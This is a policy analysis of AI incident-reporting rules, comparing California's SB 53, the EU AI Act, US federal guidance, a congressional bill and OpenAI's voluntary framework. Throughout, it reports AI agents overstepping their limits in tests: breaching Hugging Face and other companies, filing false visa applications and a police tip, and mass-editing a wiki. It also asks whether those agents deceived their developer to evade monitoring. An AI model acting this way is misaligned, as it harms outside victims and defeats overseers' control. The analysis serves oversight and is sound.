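SB 53 also caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could lose far more from the publicity than from the fine, so on the self-reporting model the fine alone gives it little reason to report a damaging incident.

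### Why the Hugging Face breach may not count

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Arnold and Llerena applied them to the Hugging Face breach.

| Category of critical safety incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), causing death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
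| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly, but only if two further conditions hold |

The fourth category also requires that the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it, and that it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the first condition is arguably met, because the test at OpenAI was meant to measure hacking skill and nobody seems to have planned for an attack on a real company. They are less sure that there was deception, because the agents may simply have used every means available to complete their task. The catastrophic-risk condition looks hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

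Because all the conditions must be met, the threshold for reporting is higher than any one of them suggests. Suppose a developer's lawyers think there is an 80% chance that the agents' conduct was deception, a 70% chance that the test was not designed to produce it, and a 20% chance that it showed the necessary increase in risk. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 11%. The company could decide in good faith that it need not report, even though it thinks two of the three conditions are probably met.

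The definition is also circular. Finding out whether the agents deceived OpenAI requires reading their logs and reasoning. Judging the increase in risk requires establishing how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents received and how hard it was to stop them. A regulator would want a report to supply these facts, but the developer needs them to decide whether SB 53 requires a report. The FDA's "reasonably suggests" test for devices is easier to apply early.

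Even a mandatory report might not have included the facts, because the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. California would also need the power to ask follow-up questions. Arnold and Llerena recommend investigative powers and the authority to change the reporting rules as officials learn which incidents matter.

### Two routes in the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer that follows the code of practice has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face breach, a five-day period would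 have run from 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence, to 25 July.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report that breach. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, since it caused no death, injury or serious property damage. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. OpenAI reported the breach anyway, in addition to its report on the German wiki. The AI Office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. An incomplete report can still be useful if the recipient has the power to ask for the rest.

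The Act has a different reporting route for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If an employer discovers that its screening software has been illegally rejecting applicants from one ethnic group, under Article 26(5) it must immediately tell the software's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. Article 73 separately requires the provider to report to the authority, normally within 15 days.

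Unlike the FDA in the pump example, the European authority should receive the user's account as well as the provider's. If the employer calls the provider and the authority on the same day, the order hardly matters. But if the employer waits for the provider's opinion before calling the authority, the provider could persuade the employer that nothing reportable happened.

Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Nobody knows yet how well these duties work, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

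### Washington's demand for disclosure

No federal law in the United States clearly requires developers to report these incidents. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told them to report immediately anyway and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's visa applications had prompted this first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). However, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

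Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of building a system through which developers can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

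The next day, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the government's term for advanced AI. The guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone outside. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

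This definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than SB 53's. It does not depend on injury, and a developer can apply it without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer could still argue that the false police tip was not "uninstructed", since Anthropic said it had asked the model to invent tasks and carry them out.

The federal government has a definition that covers most of the 2026 incidents but no power to make developers use it. The states can impose penalties, but only for incidents that meet a much narrower definition.

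The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, it creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The agencies' independence affects whether companies and outsiders will trust them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked staff at the standards institute's AI centre to report informally to one of its offices. The National Security Agency has a conflict of interest that NASA did not have with pilots. It gathers foreign intelligence by getting into computer systems, so a developer reporting an unrepaired software flaw might have the same worry that critics raised about China's 48-hour rule.

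NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

### The bill before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would make incident reporting a federal duty. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system that gives larger developers more duties, including independent audits. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. If those standards replaced the state rules, what regulators learn would depend mainly on whether Congress chose a broader definition than California's.

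OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

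An earlier House bill, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer could report such a capability before anything had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's own framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley (2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). This gave the public information that no state law clearly required. But OpenAI chooses which cases to report, so readers cannot tell whether the six are typical.

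The problem resembles Milgrom's example of a company that shows a regulator five test results out of 20. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing how many incidents it found, how it searched for them, and the rule it used to select cases. An outside auditor could then check a random sample of the incidents it left out. Without this check, a developer could comply with its own framework and still withhold its worst incidents.

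The framework also leaves private notification to the company's judgement. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

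A 72-hour limit would have shortened that delay by about four weeks, if the breach had been reportable. It would have shortened the delay for Anthropic's false police tip by much less, because most of that delay came before detection.

### Lowering the threshold

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and security failures. Developers would report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

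This would have covered most of the 2026 incidents, but developers would still have to judge the importance of their own failures. A company could say that it had expected its agents to cheat, so it learned nothing new from the behaviour. A simpler test could follow the Michigan rule on amputations, under which hospitals report a few plain facts without having to judge the cause.

A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside computer system without permission or submits false information to a real organisation. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip, regardless of what the agent was told to do. It might not cover the German wiki incident, because anyone may edit that site.

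*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The evidence for including internal use is strong, since the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The case for including near misses is also good. OpenAI's alerts in June and early July came before the breach, and a regulator could have asked why the test was still running if it had received reports of them.

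But the staff who let the test continue after the June alert might not have recognised a near miss. A developer could instead send the regulator a count of all its alerts, with a short description of each kind, so that the developer's staff would not have to decide which alerts were important.

### Overload

Such reports could arrive in very large numbers. Researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of AI security incidents in September, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). The count depends on how an incident is defined, since the German wiki could be counted as one incident or as more than 15,000 edits.

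An agency that received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each would need 40,000 hours of work, or about 22 full-time staff. A national regulator could manage this, but a small state office might not. Staff could instead read every report that involved harm to an outsider and a random 5% of the rest. That sample would be about 1,000 reports if very few involved such harm. The sample has to be random because a developer that chose the reports could leave out the most embarrassing ones.

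Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and brief notices for urgent ones, followed by a full account once the company has dealt with the problem. They argue that this would limit the burden of reporting and let staff concentrate on the response. The EU already handles reports of exploited software flaws this way. OpenAI's apology to Australia also supports early notice, since the company waited because its investigation was incomplete.

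Summary reports can keep incidents out of public view. When the FDA accepted them for surgical staplers, almost none of the malfunctions they covered appeared in the public database. An AI regulator that accepts summaries could avoid this by publishing the totals for each developer and type of incident.

### Reports from victims and evaluators

A regulator that also heard from victims could match their reports with developers' accounts, find incidents that only one side had noticed, and check the dates.

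The federal guidance asks developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. These channels help a developer find its own incidents, but they send victims to the company first and work only if victims know which company to contact. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. Until these exist, a central portal makes more sense for victims, who could describe what happened and leave the regulator to ask each developer whether it recognises the activity.

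Companies that test models for developers are another source of incident reports. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. A rule could require testing laboratories to send the same notice to the regulator and the developer. This would give a laboratory some protection, because a developer could hardly blame it for a report the law required. Without such a duty, a laboratory that depends on developers for access or income has the same reason to keep quiet as the auditors in Gujarat.

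Neither route helps much when no developer is monitoring how a model is used. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting on open models, which people can download and run themselves. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that released a model may never learn what someone else's copy does, so reports would have to come from victims, security firms or the people running the copies.

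Incidents also cross borders. Agents from American companies have affected websites in Germany and Australia, whose authorities receive no reports under American state laws. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, and wants them to cover incident disclosure. A list of one responsible contact in each country would be a small but useful addition, because principles alone would not have helped OpenAI identify which Australian office to contact.

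### What employees can report

When an incident stays inside a company, employees may be the only witnesses who could go to a regulator. SB 53 protects staff who deal with critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

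The narrow reporting threshold weakens California's whistleblower protection. If the law did not require OpenAI to report the German wiki incident, an employee who revealed the company's silence would not be reporting a violation of SB 53. To be protected, the employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the incident posed a catastrophic danger, and few people would claim that about edits to an old website. Lowering the threshold would therefore protect more employees as well as require more reports from companies.

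OpenAI disputes Reuters' account of internal resistance to a wider investigation, but the account suggests that a reporting channel for employees could matter. Employees' reports are still a poor substitute for routine company reporting, because employees risk their careers, see only part of what happened and may speak up only when an internal dispute is already serious. The channel is most useful as a check on the company's own reports.

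### Evidence and independent investigators

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach supports this proposal because it corrected OpenAI's account of the agents but could not examine the company's response.

Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations. Established cybersecurity firms have more experience with computer intrusions, but a developer could still choose a sympathetic firm and narrow the questions it examines. The trial in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the developer should assign the investigator, pay a fixed fee from a central fund and re-check some of the work. A regulator could also set the scope of the investigation. Random assignment would be difficult for now because it requires several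 organisations that understand both computer intrusions and the behaviour of AI agents.

Investigators also need records, and the researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach found gaps in the data. GovAI wants rules that specify which records developers must keep. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance already asks for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. Keeping everything from every test could be expensive, so a rule might require complete records only from tests in which an agent could reach the internet. The retention period should reflect how long companies take to find incidents. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have lost the record of the false police tip before discovering the tip.

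A report is also of limited use if nobody checks whether the problem was fixed. Michigan's inspectors found that employers had often left a hazard in place months after an amputation. GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix their failures, that someone follow up on the changes, and that the lessons be shared with other companies.

### Safe harbours and lawsuits

A candid report may state what failed, which safeguards were missing and when engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to people trying to prevent the next incident. Companies therefore have a reason to write less, or to let lawyers delay the report.

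GovAI recommends testing safe harbours that reward early and candid reports. In November, the federal task force moved in this direction, although accounts differ on who would benefit. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, describes a discussion of ways to let critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and energy firms, report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report incidents over the next 12 months. Constantin's account is more reliable because it is based on a Reuters report. Either way, agencies would still have to decide what protection to give.

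The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats, was also due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, infrastructure companies could lose that legal protection while the task force is still working on another.

A promise from federal agencies would not stop victims from suing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers agents acting on their own. This policy works against the safe harbour, because the more the government relies on lawsuits, the more a developer risks by writing down what went wrong.

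Aviation rules contain a compromise that an AI law could adopt. The FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence but can act on what it learns from other sources, and reporting kept growing under that rule. Similarly, an AI law could keep a company's report out of court while letting victims use logs and witnesses. It could exclude reckless conduct from this protection and cover only companies that report before the regulator hears from someone else, which would give them a reason to report quickly.

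The comparison with pilots has limits because a developer has shareholders and may lose more from publicity than from a penalty. A safe harbour reduces the penalties a company risks by reporting, but it gives the company little reason to report an incident it thinks nobody will discover. Random checks of logs and direct reports from victims would make discovery more likely.

### Keeping reports confidential

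Developers worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. As with software flaws, these risks are a better reason to withhold technical details than to withhold the date of an incident or the harm it caused.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody punishes them for finding problems. This could make staff more willing to search old records. But a regulator couldn't match a developer's account with a victim's if reports were combined, or see that one company kept having the same failure if they were anonymous. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting the full details and removing the names before publication, much as NASA does.

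Governments can also share too little with each other. Some state laws restrict the sharing of information from companies' assessments of internal AI use, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a national security risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company has already done most of the work once it has produced the information, so keeping it in a state office wastes that effort. But wider sharing increases the chance of a leak, and the information may reach the intelligence agencies whose involvement could make companies less candid.
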